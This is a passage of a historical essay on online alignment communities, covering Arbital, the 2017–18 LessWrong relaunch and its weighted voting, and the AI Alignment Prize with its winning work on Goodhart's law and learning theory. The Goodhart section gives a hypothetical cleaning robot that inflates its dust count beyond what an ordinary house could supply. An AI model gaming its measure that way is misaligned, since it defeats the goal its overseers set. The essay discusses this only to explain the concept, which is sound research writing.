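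Andreev concluded that people wanted better explanations and debates but would not do the work. Yudkowsky replied that the features meant to reward writers had never been built, and that he had never expected the versions that existed to attract many users. Other commenters pointed out that the team had hardly advertised the site and that, for at least part of its life, people could contribute only by invitation. That makes Arbital a poor test of whether volunteers would have written for it. Andreev admitted that the revival of LessWrong, then under way, counted somewhat against his conclusion.

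Arbital also delayed the revival of LessWrong, because Habryka waited months for it before starting work himself. Andreev thought he should have tried to move the Agent Foundations Forum onto Arbital. The forum's members were easy to reach and already wrote the kind of technical material that Arbital could display. That might have put Yudkowsky's explanations and the mathematical discussions on the same site.

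The alignment pages stayed online but were hard to find. One admirer had found them only because somebody on the Agent Foundations Forum mentioned that Yudkowsky was writing on Arbital. Another user searched Google for links from LessWrong to Arbital and found none outside the wiki, though the admirer replied that one of his own posts had linked to an Arbital page. In February 2025, more than seven years after Andreev stopped work, the LessWrong team imported Arbital's pages into LessWrong.

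### Criticism that nobody wrote down

The separation made it harder to compare the main approaches to alignment. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, published *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* on the EA Forum. He thought, with roughly 75% confidence, that other research, especially Christiano's approach, looked more promising than this part of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had already expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research when it gave MIRI a grant the year before.

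Dai objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated from what was online that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without publishing their objections. Dai had tried to find difficulties himself, but Christiano seemed to be the only person working on the approach who could answer him.

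Dai gave an example of how a lack of criticism can make an approach look simpler than it is. Christiano wanted his AI systems to remain competitive with systems whose builders did not care about safety. If a human overseer forbids a powerful but dangerous technique, a rival who allows it may have the better system, so the plan needs some way to keep up. Once a critic has pointed this out, the supporters need a more complicated argument. Dai thought MIRI's approach had been through many more exchanges of this kind. He also worried that each private critic had thought of one objection and decided it was not so bad, without knowing that others had found different ones.

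Christiano joined the discussion and disagreed. He thought his approach was closer to something people could build, and that this might more than make up for the smaller amount of discussion. Dai called that a fair point and said he did not know how to weigh the two considerations. Dai had guessed his figure of ten from public writing and could not know what researchers said to one another in private. But this was also his complaint, because private objections did not help Dewey or anyone else who had to decide which research to support.

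The camps did sometimes answer one another. They did so under Dewey's post, though that was on the EA Forum rather than Christiano's blog or MIRI's forum. Andreev mentioned another case, in which Jessica Taylor mediated a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano and then wrote a public summary of it. He remembered it because such summaries were so unusual.

By March 2018 there were enough such exchanges for Issa Rice to start collecting them. He compiled a *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (2018) and a *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (2018). Newcomers could use these lists to follow the arguments from one site to the next, but Rice published the first list on yet another site, the Cause Prioritization Wiki.

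## The relaunch of LessWrong in 2017

In November 2016 Anna Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), asked rationalists to start writing in one place again. Her post brought some old users back for a week or two and won support for a more thorough attempt. Over the next sixteen months a small team wrote new software, copied the old posts into it and replaced the old site.

### Salamon's case for a single conversation

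Salamon set out her argument in numbered steps in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016). She first claimed that the world is caught in a "deadly puzzle" and needs exceptionally good thinking to survive it, and then that rationalists and effective altruists had a real chance of helping. She knew this sounded like hubris, but she thought their track record partly justified the claim.

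To help, they would have to think cumulatively, each person building on what others had already worked out. She wanted them to do this for technical problems in AI safety, the wider world in which those problems arise, and methods of thinking in general. She argued that this is easier when there is a single conversation, meaning a place where people reply to one another, share terms, build on arguments that others already accept as probably sound, and take notice when someone points out an error.

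Such a conversation works better if everyone can assume the others have read certain texts. LessWrong had once provided this common reading, but in 2016 five rationalists who met at a party could not assume that they had all read any particular post. There was also no site where writers could rely on people to read and respond to a post that got enough upvotes. Wei Dai's complaint the following year about the unpublished objections to Paul Christiano's approach fits her description well.

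The weakest step in Salamon's argument is the move from a single conversation to a single website. Physicists publish in many journals, but they still build on one another's work because they share textbooks and routinely cite earlier papers. This objection does not defeat her argument, because she called a single conversation "pretty helpful" and did not claim that it was necessary. Rationalists also had no journals, and their only textbook was Yudkowsky's essays.

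Alexandros replied that the old site should be archived and replaced with a page of links modelled on Hacker News, where programmers share and discuss articles from elsewhere. Writers would keep their own blogs, though the site might host some posts too, and readers would discuss everything in one place. He argued that LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson on its first day because writers had to publish on the site to have their work discussed there. He also blamed the custom against discussing politics for Scott Alexander's departure. He thought the new site, whatever its form, needed a clear owner, a dedicated leader and broad support for one simple plan.

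Other users suggested that bloggers could copy their posts to LessWrong. One writer warned that this might hurt small blogs, because Google would rank the copy on the better-known site first and treat the original as a duplicate. Readers would also have less reason to visit the blog. A link page avoids both problems by sending readers to the author's own site. Another blogger saw a trade-off between attracting more of the scattered writers and keeping consistent standards. The old LessWrong had such strict standards that posting was intimidating, but he had liked that almost every post was good. A list of links could include everyone but would have no common standard.

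Salamon did not defend the old site's management. She proposed that Vaniver (Matthew Graves), who was already a moderator, become the site's "benevolent dictator for life", a programmers' joke title for someone with the final say on a project. Several users seconded her, though some wanted to hear about other candidates first, and Vaniver delayed accepting so that people could suggest them.

### A week or two of renewed activity

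Salamon's post, and one by Sarah Constantin called "A Return to Discussion", brought some long-standing users back to the old site. Raymond Arnold, who later worked on the new site, reviewed the results in January 2017 in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*. He wrote that after a week or two of heavy activity, good posts were still appearing but were less inspiring than those of the first week. He could not tell whether people needed to try harder or do something different.

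Arnold found the quality of the comments discouraging. He thought it helped that on Facebook, the person who starts a discussion can delete annoying replies. He also disliked posts that consisted only of a link, because they took him away from LessWrong when he wanted to be there. This was a problem for Alexandros's plan to make the site mainly links. Other users asked for at least a sentence or two explaining why they should click.

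Some who replied blamed the ban on downvoting, which had begun on 1 December 2016, days after Salamon's post. Vaniver thought one could argue that the effort lost momentum when the site's best answer to abusive voting was to disable downvotes for everyone. Arnold doubted this because he did not think the site had been much good a month earlier, when downvotes still worked. Another user replied that downvoting mostly works slowly, because people take time to change their habits or decide to leave. He added that if bad posts fall from half of the total to under a third, the site also gains contributions from everyone who would have left had the share stayed at half.

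Gordon Seidoh Worley stayed away for a different reason. He could not share LessWrong posts widely because the site was respectable only among its own members. Even an anonymous blog would be neutral by comparison, so writers who wanted a wider audience had good reason to publish elsewhere. Better voting rules would not solve this problem, which Qiaochu Yuan said was a major reason he was reluctant to write posts.

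A good appeal brought people back for a short time without any change to the software, but the revival was too brief to show what would have kept them there. In the same discussion, Vaniver announced that he and others were creating an organisation with LessWrong as its main project and had decided to abandon the old code. His optimistic estimate was that they would be ready to move the database in two weeks, but the switch took another fourteen months.

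Much of the delay was because the existing code was hard to change. One programmer tried to add a single page where administrators could see who had voted on a comment, which would have helped the moderators against Eugine Nier's extra accounts. After four to six hours he was still working out how the existing software worked, and he gave up because he expected to need another ten to fifteen hours.

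### The team and its money

Vaniver had been trying to organise improvements to the site since 2015. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), he admitted that he had lacked some of the necessary skills and had never had time to make the project his first priority. Early in 2017 he talked to Oliver Habryka, who joined and did most of the work from then on. Ben Pace ran the project with Habryka, Arnold worked on it part-time, and Vaniver supported it part-time while working at MIRI. Eric Rogstad, who had left Arbital that year, helped design the architecture, and Harmanas Chopra helped with the karma system and user interviews.

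The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, gave the project $80,000, and Rogstad gave $10,000 of his own. The money went to salaries and maintenance. The project legally belonged to CFAR, which helped with the accounts and allowed donors to claim tax relief. A user of the old site had estimated that replacing its code would take a year of full-time work and cost about $100,000. The team therefore had roughly enough to pay one programmer for a year, which was far more than volunteers had ever had.

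The new site first ran as a closed beta at a separate address, with a copy of the old database. On 20 September 2017 the team opened it to anyone who wanted an account. The team promised that once the beta ended, veteran users of the old LessWrong would vote on whether the new site should take over the old one's address.

### Habryka's three bottlenecks

Five days before the public beta, Habryka described three problems he thought were holding LessWrong back, apart from the lack of anyone in charge. Users could not easily build on past work, readers had to search through too much poor writing, and moderators had inadequate tools.

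Habryka explained the difficulty of building on past work by comparing rationalists to physicists with no journals, no publishers and a single textbook about ten years old. Good new essays could not be added to the textbook, and nobody revised its existing chapters. The new front page therefore displayed Yudkowsky's edited essays, a selection of Alexander's best posts and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story as core readings. Habryka expected this set to change as people wrote better things.

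Users could also make sequences from their own posts or other people's, so someone good at selecting and arranging posts could contribute without writing anything new. Readers could vote and comment on a sequence as a whole, and the team intended to feature the best ones. Alignment writers could now give a ten-part argument a fixed order and its own page, instead of publishing it as ten separate posts that moved down a list as newer ones appeared. The site recorded which posts each user had read, and the team planned to award a badge for finishing a sequence. One user suggested adding quizzes, since people could earn the badge by scrolling to the end without understanding the posts.

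To separate good writing from the rest, Habryka changed where posts appeared. A new post first appeared only on the author's blog-like personal page and on the front pages of users who subscribed to that author. Authors with enough karma could then put it on the main front page, as could moderators with the author's permission. The front page ranked posts by karma and age, so popular posts rose and later made room for newer ones. Beginners could publish naive essays without putting them in front of every reader, and a newcomer who wrote something excellent could still reach everyone.

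Moderators would also choose an average of three posts a week for a featured list, which people could receive by email. The site later called this curation. Moderators would pick posts that seemed important enough for the whole community to know about. This relied on judgement as much as the promotions that had puzzled users of the old site in 2010, and a subscriber who read only the emails would see only the alignment posts that a few moderators had picked. But posts that weren't picked could still appear on the front page, so authors risked less than they had in Main.

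Besides giving moderators the tools to trace and cancel abusive votes, the team planned to spread the work of moderation among more people. Its outline for the closed beta, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), describes a large group of trusted users, the Sunshine Regiment, who could hide comments or suspend a thread until people had calmed down. There had been few moderators before, and according to the outline they tended to burn out.

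Trusted authors would be able to moderate discussions under their own posts, as they could on a personal blog. People who had left LessWrong wanted this, but it risked harming the sort of conversation Salamon hoped for, because an author could remove a correct objection as easily as a rude one. For writers who preferred to keep their blogs, the team built a way to copy each new post to LessWrong automatically, either as a link or in full. The new site gave bloggers some of the independence Alexandros had asked for, while encouraging readers to hold the discussion on LessWrong.

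A user called richardbatty worried that the team was building the new site for existing members. He asked whether the team had interviewed psychologists, political advisers, national security experts or synthetic biologists, whose knowledge would matter for the problems the community cared about. He thought names from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, such as the Sunshine Regiment, might put such people off, and he wanted writers to use academic terms where they existed.

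Habryka replied that most popular online forums are strange and have strong cultures of their own, and that new forums fail far more often because they are dull. He added that some of LessWrong's oddities came from careful thought about how to argue well. Richardbatty answered that strangeness was his lesser point and that he mainly wanted the team to test the site on outsiders. Habryka had a good answer about the names but a weaker one about the testing. He had done dozens of interviews, but by his description they were with users and authors in the community, who could not tell him what kept outsiders away.

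### The vote of March 2018

Vaniver called the promised vote on 11 March 2018, in *Leaving beta* (2018). Anyone who had at least 1,000 karma on the old site in September 2017 could vote. If more than half of the votes were against the move, the new site would not get the lesswrong.com address, and the old one would probably become a static archive of its posts.

Voters could not choose to keep the old site running. Vaniver explained that regulars had agreed the site felt like a ghost town. Newcomers who followed a link to one of Yudkowsky's essays would look at the recent discussions, find them disappointing and leave. Trike, the company that hosted the site, was also having trouble installing security updates on its old code and no longer wanted the responsibility.

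Many comments under *Leaving beta* on the new site were warm, but others were serious complaints. The comment editor treated underscores as formatting marks and removed them from pasted web addresses, which broke the links. An organiser in San Francisco said that LessWrong was still the main source of newcomers to the local meetup. The new site no longer listed nearby meetups beside every page, as the old one had. Arnold answered that the team had left out side columns on purpose because they distract readers.

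People with old browsers or slow computers had particular trouble with the new site. Some of them used GreaterWrong, an alternative interface that ran without most of the new site's demanding code. Habryka said the main site had thirty times as much traffic as GreaterWrong, so he did not think the alternative excused the main site's faults. One voter wanted the team to fix the editor before the migration, but found no box for "migrate later" and left both boxes empty.

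According to *LW migration announcement* (2018), 102 people voted to move LessWrong to the new site and 15 voted to archive it, which was 87% in favour on a turnout of 31% of the 376 eligible voters. The vote closed after about a week, and at least one regular who visited less often than that missed it. Anyone who preferred the old site had to choose between a new site they disliked and no active site, so the result shows that voters wanted LessWrong to continue but is weaker evidence that they liked the new design.

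On 22 March 2018, lesswrong.com began to lead to the new site. Old links still worked, which mattered because the community's arguments referred to posts up to nine years old. The team also added users' karma from the old Reddit-style site to what they had earned during the beta, although karma was worth considerably more in the new system.

### Weighted voting

On the old LessWrong, every vote on a comment counted for one point. Habryka thought that people who regularly produce insights are better at recognising them, so they should have more influence over what others see. Under the rule he announced in 2017, a vote was worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma. A user with 25 karma (5²) had a vote worth 2, one with 125 (5³) had a vote worth 3, and one with 15,625 (5⁶) had a vote worth 6.

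Each extra point of voting power required five times as much karma. A user with 15,625 karma had 625 times as much karma as a user with 25, but only three times the voting power.

Habryka was also experimenting with a more elaborate method called Eigenkarma, in which a user's karma would depend on upvotes from other users, each weighted by the voter's own karma. Google used a similar method to rank web pages, counting a link from an important page for more than a link from an obscure one. Although the scores depend on one another, a computer can calculate them by giving everyone equal karma at first, then repeatedly recalculating every score until the proportions between them stop changing.

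A group of fake accounts could try to exploit this by upvoting one another, so one commenter proposed that all trust should start from a few accounts named by the site's owners. He accepted that this was unfair, but argued that someone who can create a thousand accounts can exploit any system that treats all accounts alike. The simple logarithm was open to the same trick. One account with 25,000 karma would have a vote worth about 6.3, but ten accounts with 2,500 each would have votes worth almost 49 combined. Under that rule, protection had to come from the moderators' tools and the effort of earning karma on each account.

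By July 2018, LessWrong had replaced the base 5 rule with two kinds of vote, normal and strong. According to the Alignment Forum's *Vote strength*, a normal vote on LessWrong counts for 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A user casts a strong vote by holding the button down, and the vote's value rises with the user's karma. The EA Forum, which runs on LessWrong's code, gives a full scale for strong votes in its own *Vote strength*, though LessWrong's values may have differed at times. The table compares these values with the 2017 rule.

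| Voter's karma | Any vote, 2017 rule | Normal vote, later rule | Strong vote, later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 6.3 | 2 | 10 |

The later rule made ordinary votes more equal but strong votes less equal, so its effect depended largely on how often people used strong votes. At first the software gave every comment a strong upvote from its author. One user pointed out that because most comments attracted few other votes, their scores reflected who had written them more than what anyone else thought. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) changed the default to a normal upvote for comments but kept the strong upvote for posts. On the scale in the table, a post by someone with 25,000 karma would start with 10 points, while a newcomer's would start with 1. The front page ranked posts partly by karma, so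 the established author's post started with an advantage.

The same update included a plan to make a user's strong votes weaker the more they cast. A later critic still complained that the system relied on users' restraint. Another user pointed out that a strong vote from someone with a lot of karma was hardly anonymous, because if two people were arguing and one comment suddenly lost nine points, everybody could guess who had cast the vote.

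Another objection was that karma measures how much people write as well as how good it is. Someone who posts a hundred adequate comments can overtake the author of three excellent essays. In the discussion under *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, one user suggested a formula to correct this:

K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here K is karma, U and D are a user's upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how many times people have read them. Each downvote cancels three upvotes. If someone writes ten times as much at the same quality, upvotes and reads both rise tenfold and cancel out. Karma then only doubles, because 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2.

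Another commenter thought that dividing by reads would punish anyone whose essay became popular outside the community, since strangers read without voting. Someone else defended tying influence to quantity, because a troll who had to write a great deal to earn influence would find it hard to start again after a ban. Habryka agreed that prolific writers had an advantage and suggested other remedies, such as a limited supply of special awards, but the scale that followed still used total karma.

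Most of the published objections about entrenchment come from the EA Forum. CEA announced in *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement* that it would move that forum to the new LessWrong code, and users there later argued about the voting system that came with it. A commenter under *Please don't vote brigade* thought that popular users might fail to appreciate newcomers' unfamiliar perspectives, and objected that karma earned on one subject gives people more say on all the others. This was also true on LessWrong, where a user who had earned karma with self-help advice had a heavier vote on alignment posts than a mathematician who had just joined.

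In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a user was alarmed that insiders could have sixteen times the voting power of outsiders. That ratio requires 500,000 karma, and another user in the discussion said that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000, so the largest real ratio there was about nine to one. This is still a lot on a comment that only three or four people vote on, as *Revisiting the karma system* pointed out. That post also called it excessive that fewer than a dozen posts had been enough to earn a strong vote worth 5.

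Defenders of the system had answered that the logarithm keeps differences small. Habryka also argued that equal votes are biased too, because when a post becomes popular on most websites, the new users it attracts decide the score and regulars can no longer tell what the votes mean. He later said that weighted voting was messy but felt like the most helpful thing he had worked on for LessWrong. However, he had introduced the system himself, and nobody ran the site with equal votes for comparison.

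The effect of weighted voting on alignment writing probably depended on which users had the most karma. If many of them understood decision theory, their votes would have protected technical posts from the preference for easy material that people had complained about in 2013. But users who had earned their karma on other subjects could just as well have voted those posts down.

### Activity up to 2021

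Ruben Bloom's 2019 counts showed that posting, voting and viewing had recovered after the relaunch, while commenting remained far below its old level. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed LessWrong as one of about a dozen organisations concerned with the long-term future, and concluded that the community had recovered from its decline. He warned readers not to base real decisions on his evaluations, and said that he used his charts of LessWrong's activity mainly to check what he already believed.

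One of his measures was how many of each year's new users had gone on to earn more than 500 or 1,000 karma. He put the number of highly engaged newcomers at around ten a year. He noted that this measure undercounts recent newcomers, because they have had less time to collect karma. But weighted voting distorts it in the other direction, because a single strong vote could now give a writer as many points as several votes on the old site. This made 500 karma easier to earn in 2020 than in 2012.

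Sempere also counted how many people had voted on posts, ignoring the weight of their votes, which avoids this problem. He found about 40,000 votes in 2020 and assumed that every 100 represented two weeks of a researcher's work. That gives 800 weeks, which he rounded to 200 months, or 17 years of work by one person. LessWrong had about six staff, so by this estimate it helped to produce nearly three years of research for each year of work by a staff member.

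The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that 100 votes represent two weeks of work, which Sempere called a rough approximation. His conclusion would hold even if 100 votes represented only about four working days, because the site would still produce more research than its staff could have done in the same time. However, the votes went to posts on every subject. A witty essay about productivity could collect as many votes as a new result on corrigibility, so the total doesn't show how much of the work was alignment research. Sempere did list six alignment posts that the moderators had curated in roughly the preceding three months, so the subject was prominent among the posts they recommended.

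The redesign's contribution to the recovery is hard to separate from other changes, because the new site arrived together with paid staff, working downvotes, better defences against abuse and the publicity of a relaunch. Any of these might have revived the old site too, if somebody had been able to maintain its code. Interest in AI safety was also growing, which would have brought writers to almost any active forum on the subject. Post counts can also overstate the recovery, because automatic copying from blogs adds posts to LessWrong's total even when the bloggers write no more than before.

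Sempere himself asked whether people would have written many of the posts elsewhere. MIRI employees, who were already paid to do research, had written about a quarter of the most upvoted ones. But of the 14 people who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned more than 500 karma, only about three belonged to organisations connected with effective altruism. The others had no such employer to publish their work, so LessWrong may have made more difference to them. Christiano's "My research methodology" was among the six curated posts, but he already had a blog and a job in alignment research, and would very likely have written it anyway. In such cases LessWrong contributed readers who could argue with the post in the comments.

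## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2018

On 3 November 2017, six weeks after the rebuilt LessWrong opened its public beta, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano announced cash prizes for new writing on AI alignment. Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Slepnev, a long-standing LessWrong user who posted as cousin_it, ran the contest, and Christiano paid for it. They made 17 awards totaling $60,000 over four rounds, then stopped because fewer and fewer people were entering.

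### Rules and results

Anyone could enter a paper or blog post of any length, as long as it was their own work, contained new ideas about alignment and had only recently appeared online. The subject could be technical, philosophical or strategic. According to *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (2017), the organisers did not want general AI research or work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems. They said they would judge entries subjectively. The rules for the first two rounds gave Christiano the final decision, but from the second set of results on, Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the winners in their own names and mentioned Christiano only as the funder.

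Entrants therefore needed no karma or invitation, unlike people who wanted to post on the Agent Foundations Forum. Mowshowitz wrote in March 2018 that one of the prize's main goals was to raise the standing of ideas that people published on their own sites. Qiaochu Yuan said after the first round that he might have entered if he had realised that blog posts were eligible.

Slepnev emailed comments to people who entered early so that they could improve their work before the deadline. One entrant asked him to publish a list of all the entries. He refused because he thought much of the prize's value came from directing attention only to the winners. Another entrant replied that the organisers could publish everything with clear labels and let readers choose, but the organisers still listed only the winners.

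As cousin_it reported in *Announcement* (2018), the first round brought in far more good work than the organisers had hoped for, and they tripled the planned prize money. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced the third round's results that summer.

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Promised | Paid | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant ($5,000); Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld ($2,000 each) |
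| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ($5,000 jointly); Garrabrant ($4,000); Stuart Armstrong ($3,000); Kosoy ($2,000); Alex Zhu ($1,000) |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | from 12 participants | $10,000 | $10,000 | Kosoy ($7,500); Alexander Turner ($2,500) |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Turner ($7,500); Abram Demski and Garrabrant ($7,500 jointly); Ryan Carey and Wei Dai ($2,500 each) |

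During the second round, Christiano offered a separate $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed. Dai had complained the year before that people with doubts about this approach kept them to themselves, and Christiano's offer gave them a reason to write their doubts down.

### What the judges rewarded

The winning works fall roughly into five groups, although some fit more than one. Mennen won for two posts, one on decision theory and one on learning the goals of simple agents.

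| Subject | Awards | Total | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of learning agents | 4 | $16,500 | Kosoy (three times), Everitt and Hutter |
| Safeguards, side effects and corrigibility | 4 | $14,500 | Turner (twice), Baumann, Carey |
| General concepts and ways of framing problems | 4 | $12,000 | Garrabrant (twice), Maxwell, Zhu |
| Decision theory and the foundations of agency | 3 | $11,500 | Demski and Garrabrant, Mennen, Oesterheld |
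| What human values are and how they can go wrong | 2 | $5,500 | Armstrong, Dai |

Nearly all of this is theory or philosophy. The organisers had also asked for strategic work. They received a paper on military AI in the second round and a proposal to tax robots as heavily as human labour in the third, but neither won. The winning authors' closest entry to strategy was a post by Garrabrant about how to ask people when they expect advanced AI. Because the organisers never published the full list of entries, outsiders cannot tell whether the judges disliked strategy or just received little good work on it.

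The judges rewarded Maxwell's entry even though they said they were not fans of its overall proposal, because they liked the philosophical ideas that came with it. They also valued work that made other people think, and praised Zhu's posts and Turner's first winning posts for the discussion that followed.

Researchers at MIRI won six awards totalling $28,000, a little under half of the prize money. Two awards went to the Foundational Research Institute, which aimed to prevent severe suffering in the future, and one went to Armstrong at FHI. Everitt and Hutter were at the Australian National University, and Everitt was also at DeepMind. The organisers described Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, who received $5,000 between them, as unaffiliated. Turner, who won $10,000, was a student. The announcements gave no affiliation for Carey or Dai.

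MIRI's large share is weak evidence of favouritism. Christiano had moved away from MIRI's approach years earlier and had no obvious reason to prefer it. MIRI's researchers were also among the few people paid to work on alignment who regularly wrote about it in public. But Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three times and Turner twice, so these three had a part in eight of the 17 awards. Someone who mainly wanted to support them could have given them grants without organising a contest.

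Because its two organisers read every entry closely, the prize could also reward posts, even difficult ones, that few LessWrong readers had voted for. For the second round Garrabrant submitted four posts and remarked that the more he liked one of them, the less karma it had. The site's moderators had curated the two with the most karma. He wondered whether important insights are harder for readers to follow or whether the pattern was just noise. A reader who had upvoted three of the four said that the remaining post offered advice that did not convince him, while the others only introduced concepts, which are easier to endorse. Slepnev accepted all four as a single entry.

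### The Goodhart Taxonomy

Garrabrant's blog post "Goodhart Taxonomy", about Goodhart's law, won the first round. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four kinds and illustrated them all with height and basketball skill, which tend to go together.

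He called the mildest kind regressional. Suppose a coach wants skilled players but can measure only height. The tallest candidate is probably better than average, but is unlikely to be the best, because other things besides height affect skill. In symbols, the measure U is the sum of the goal V and some unrelated noise X:

U = V + X

Whoever picks the highest U gets a high V, but also a high X. If V and X are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected value of the goal is

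E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

When the noise varies as much as the goal does, the fraction is one half. If a candidate scores 30 points above average on such a measure, we should still expect them to be above average on the goal, but by only 15 points.

In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball, which will not make them taller.

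The extremal kind appears when the measure goes far outside the range in which anyone observed its connection to the goal. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was almost nine feet tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A coach who kept selecting for height would eventually pick someone who could not play. The robot that earns a point for every gram of dust is another example. In an ordinary week of cleaning, more dust in the bag means a cleaner floor, but this stops being true when the robot raises its count beyond what an ordinary house could supply.

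The adversarial kind needs a second party with aims of its own. If a team announces that it recruits by height, hopeful players will lie about how tall they are. Eugine Nier's downvoting on the old LessWrong is a similar case, since the site treated votes as a sign of quality.

The distinctions are useful because each kind needs a different remedy. A more accurate measure reduces the regressional error but does nothing about people who lie. One proposed remedy for the extremal kind is quantilization, in which a system picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take, instead of taking the action with the highest score. Kosoy won a second-round award for a mathematical treatment of this idea.

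David Manheim then worked with Garrabrant to turn the post, which had begun as an unfinished draft, into a more formal paper. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" appeared in March 2018, within about three months of the post. Manheim wanted to clear up what he saw as confusion between the causal and adversarial kinds of Goodhart's law. The paper left out the implications for AI, partly because the collaborators found it hard to agree on them and partly because he wanted people in other fields to read it. He put his own views on AI in a separate LessWrong post and entered both in the second round, but neither won.

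### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy won the third round with "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda", an essay explaining what she was trying to prove and why. Her earlier work had been hard to follow for anyone who didn't know the mathematics. Mowshowitz and Slepnev called the essay much more accessible, and were especially pleased that it explained her reasoning in enough detail for others to disagree with it.

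The agenda rests on the view that alignment needs a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and that learning theory is a good place to start. Learning theory studies how well a system can do when it begins without knowing its surroundings. Its basic measure is regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward it could have collected had it known its surroundings from the beginning:

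Regret(T) = V*(T) − V(T)

Here T is the number of steps, V(T) is the total reward the agent expects to collect in that time, and V*(T) is the total for an agent with full knowledge. Researchers try to prove that regret grows more slowly than T. If regret grows like the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000 steps, so the average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the agent learns.

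Such proofs usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Outside a laboratory, it may face what Kosoy called traps, actions with permanent and terrible consequences. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, but if it tries them all it will eventually fall into a trap. No learning method can guarantee low regret in every environment with traps.

Kosoy's proposed solution, delegative reinforcement learning, had been among the winners of the first round. When the agent isn't sure that an action is safe, it can hand the decision to a human adviser and watch what the adviser does. If the adviser reliably avoids traps and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent can learn which actions are safe and gradually take over. Kosoy proved a bound on the agent's regret under these assumptions. In the agenda, she made this result part of a larger plan that also covered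 learning human values and keeping a system safe while it improves itself.

Much depends on the assumption about the adviser. A person can steer a household robot away from the stairs, but may not recognise a trap in a situation no human has faced, and an advanced AI system would meet many such situations. Readers can find weak points like this one much more easily in an essay that states its assumptions plainly than in the theorems alone.

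### The 67-page paper

The strongest criticism of the prize began with the second-round winner, Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*. The 67-page paper set out many ways in which a learning system can end up pursuing the wrong thing. A reader pointed out that it must have been under way already and had come out at the right time. He did not see the point of paying for it if the organisers wanted to cause work that would not otherwise have happened. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money.

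Christiano evidently wrote the main reply, since its writer said he would keep any money the prize saved. He wanted good alignment work to earn money reliably, and he thought that paying only for work the prize had caused would not help bring that about. It would also be hard to do fairly. Nobody can know what a researcher would have done without a prize, so every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had made a difference. He already disliked the social pressure to make such claims.

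Another reader thought the prize was supposed to make useful work on AI safety more prestigious, which only required people to trust that the judges were choosing the most useful entries. The objector still thought this paper was a clear case, well outside any fuzzy boundary. When someone asked how a rule could draw that boundary, another reader advised against writing one because, by Goodhart's law, entrants would learn to game any measure of whether the prize had caused their work.

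Some writers said the prize had motivated them. Garrabrant had left "Goodhart Taxonomy" about a fifth finished in his drafts for months. He said he would probably not have completed it without the prize, and that finishing it got him writing in public and led to his later posts. Kosoy thought that without the prize she would probably not have written her agenda, or would have written it much later, because she normally disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. The LessWrong user SilentCal had begun to put real effort into alignment because of the prize, and was sure the money was not the reason. SilentCal had once argued with one of the winners on the site as an equal, and guessed that the prize had shown people that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

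Winners may flatter the people who have just paid them, but Garrabrant's mention of a half-forgotten draft is specific, and Kosoy wrote after the prize had closed. There is equally specific evidence against the prize's influence. Turner developed his first winning idea as part of an application to CHAI and a statistics project, working on it for perhaps five to ten hours a week alongside his other research. Mennen thought of his idea about learning goals at a summer programme in 2017, before the prize existed. At least one reader considered writing something for the money and never did.

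Garrabrant and Kosoy were already researchers, and for them the prize seems to have worked as a deadline and permission to publish something less than a finished paper. It did less to bring in new people. One reader who had lost interest after the first round complained that the money was going to people who would have done the work anyway. A member of the LessWrong team replied that this was to be expected at first. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, he argued, they will win the early prizes, and newcomers will spend months preparing only when they believe the prizes will still exist when they finish. He thought this could take more than a year and that organisers should promise in advance to keep paying.

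Christiano's defence also required people to expect further payments, because paying for finished work can't encourage future work otherwise. The prize ran for 14 months.

### Why entries fell

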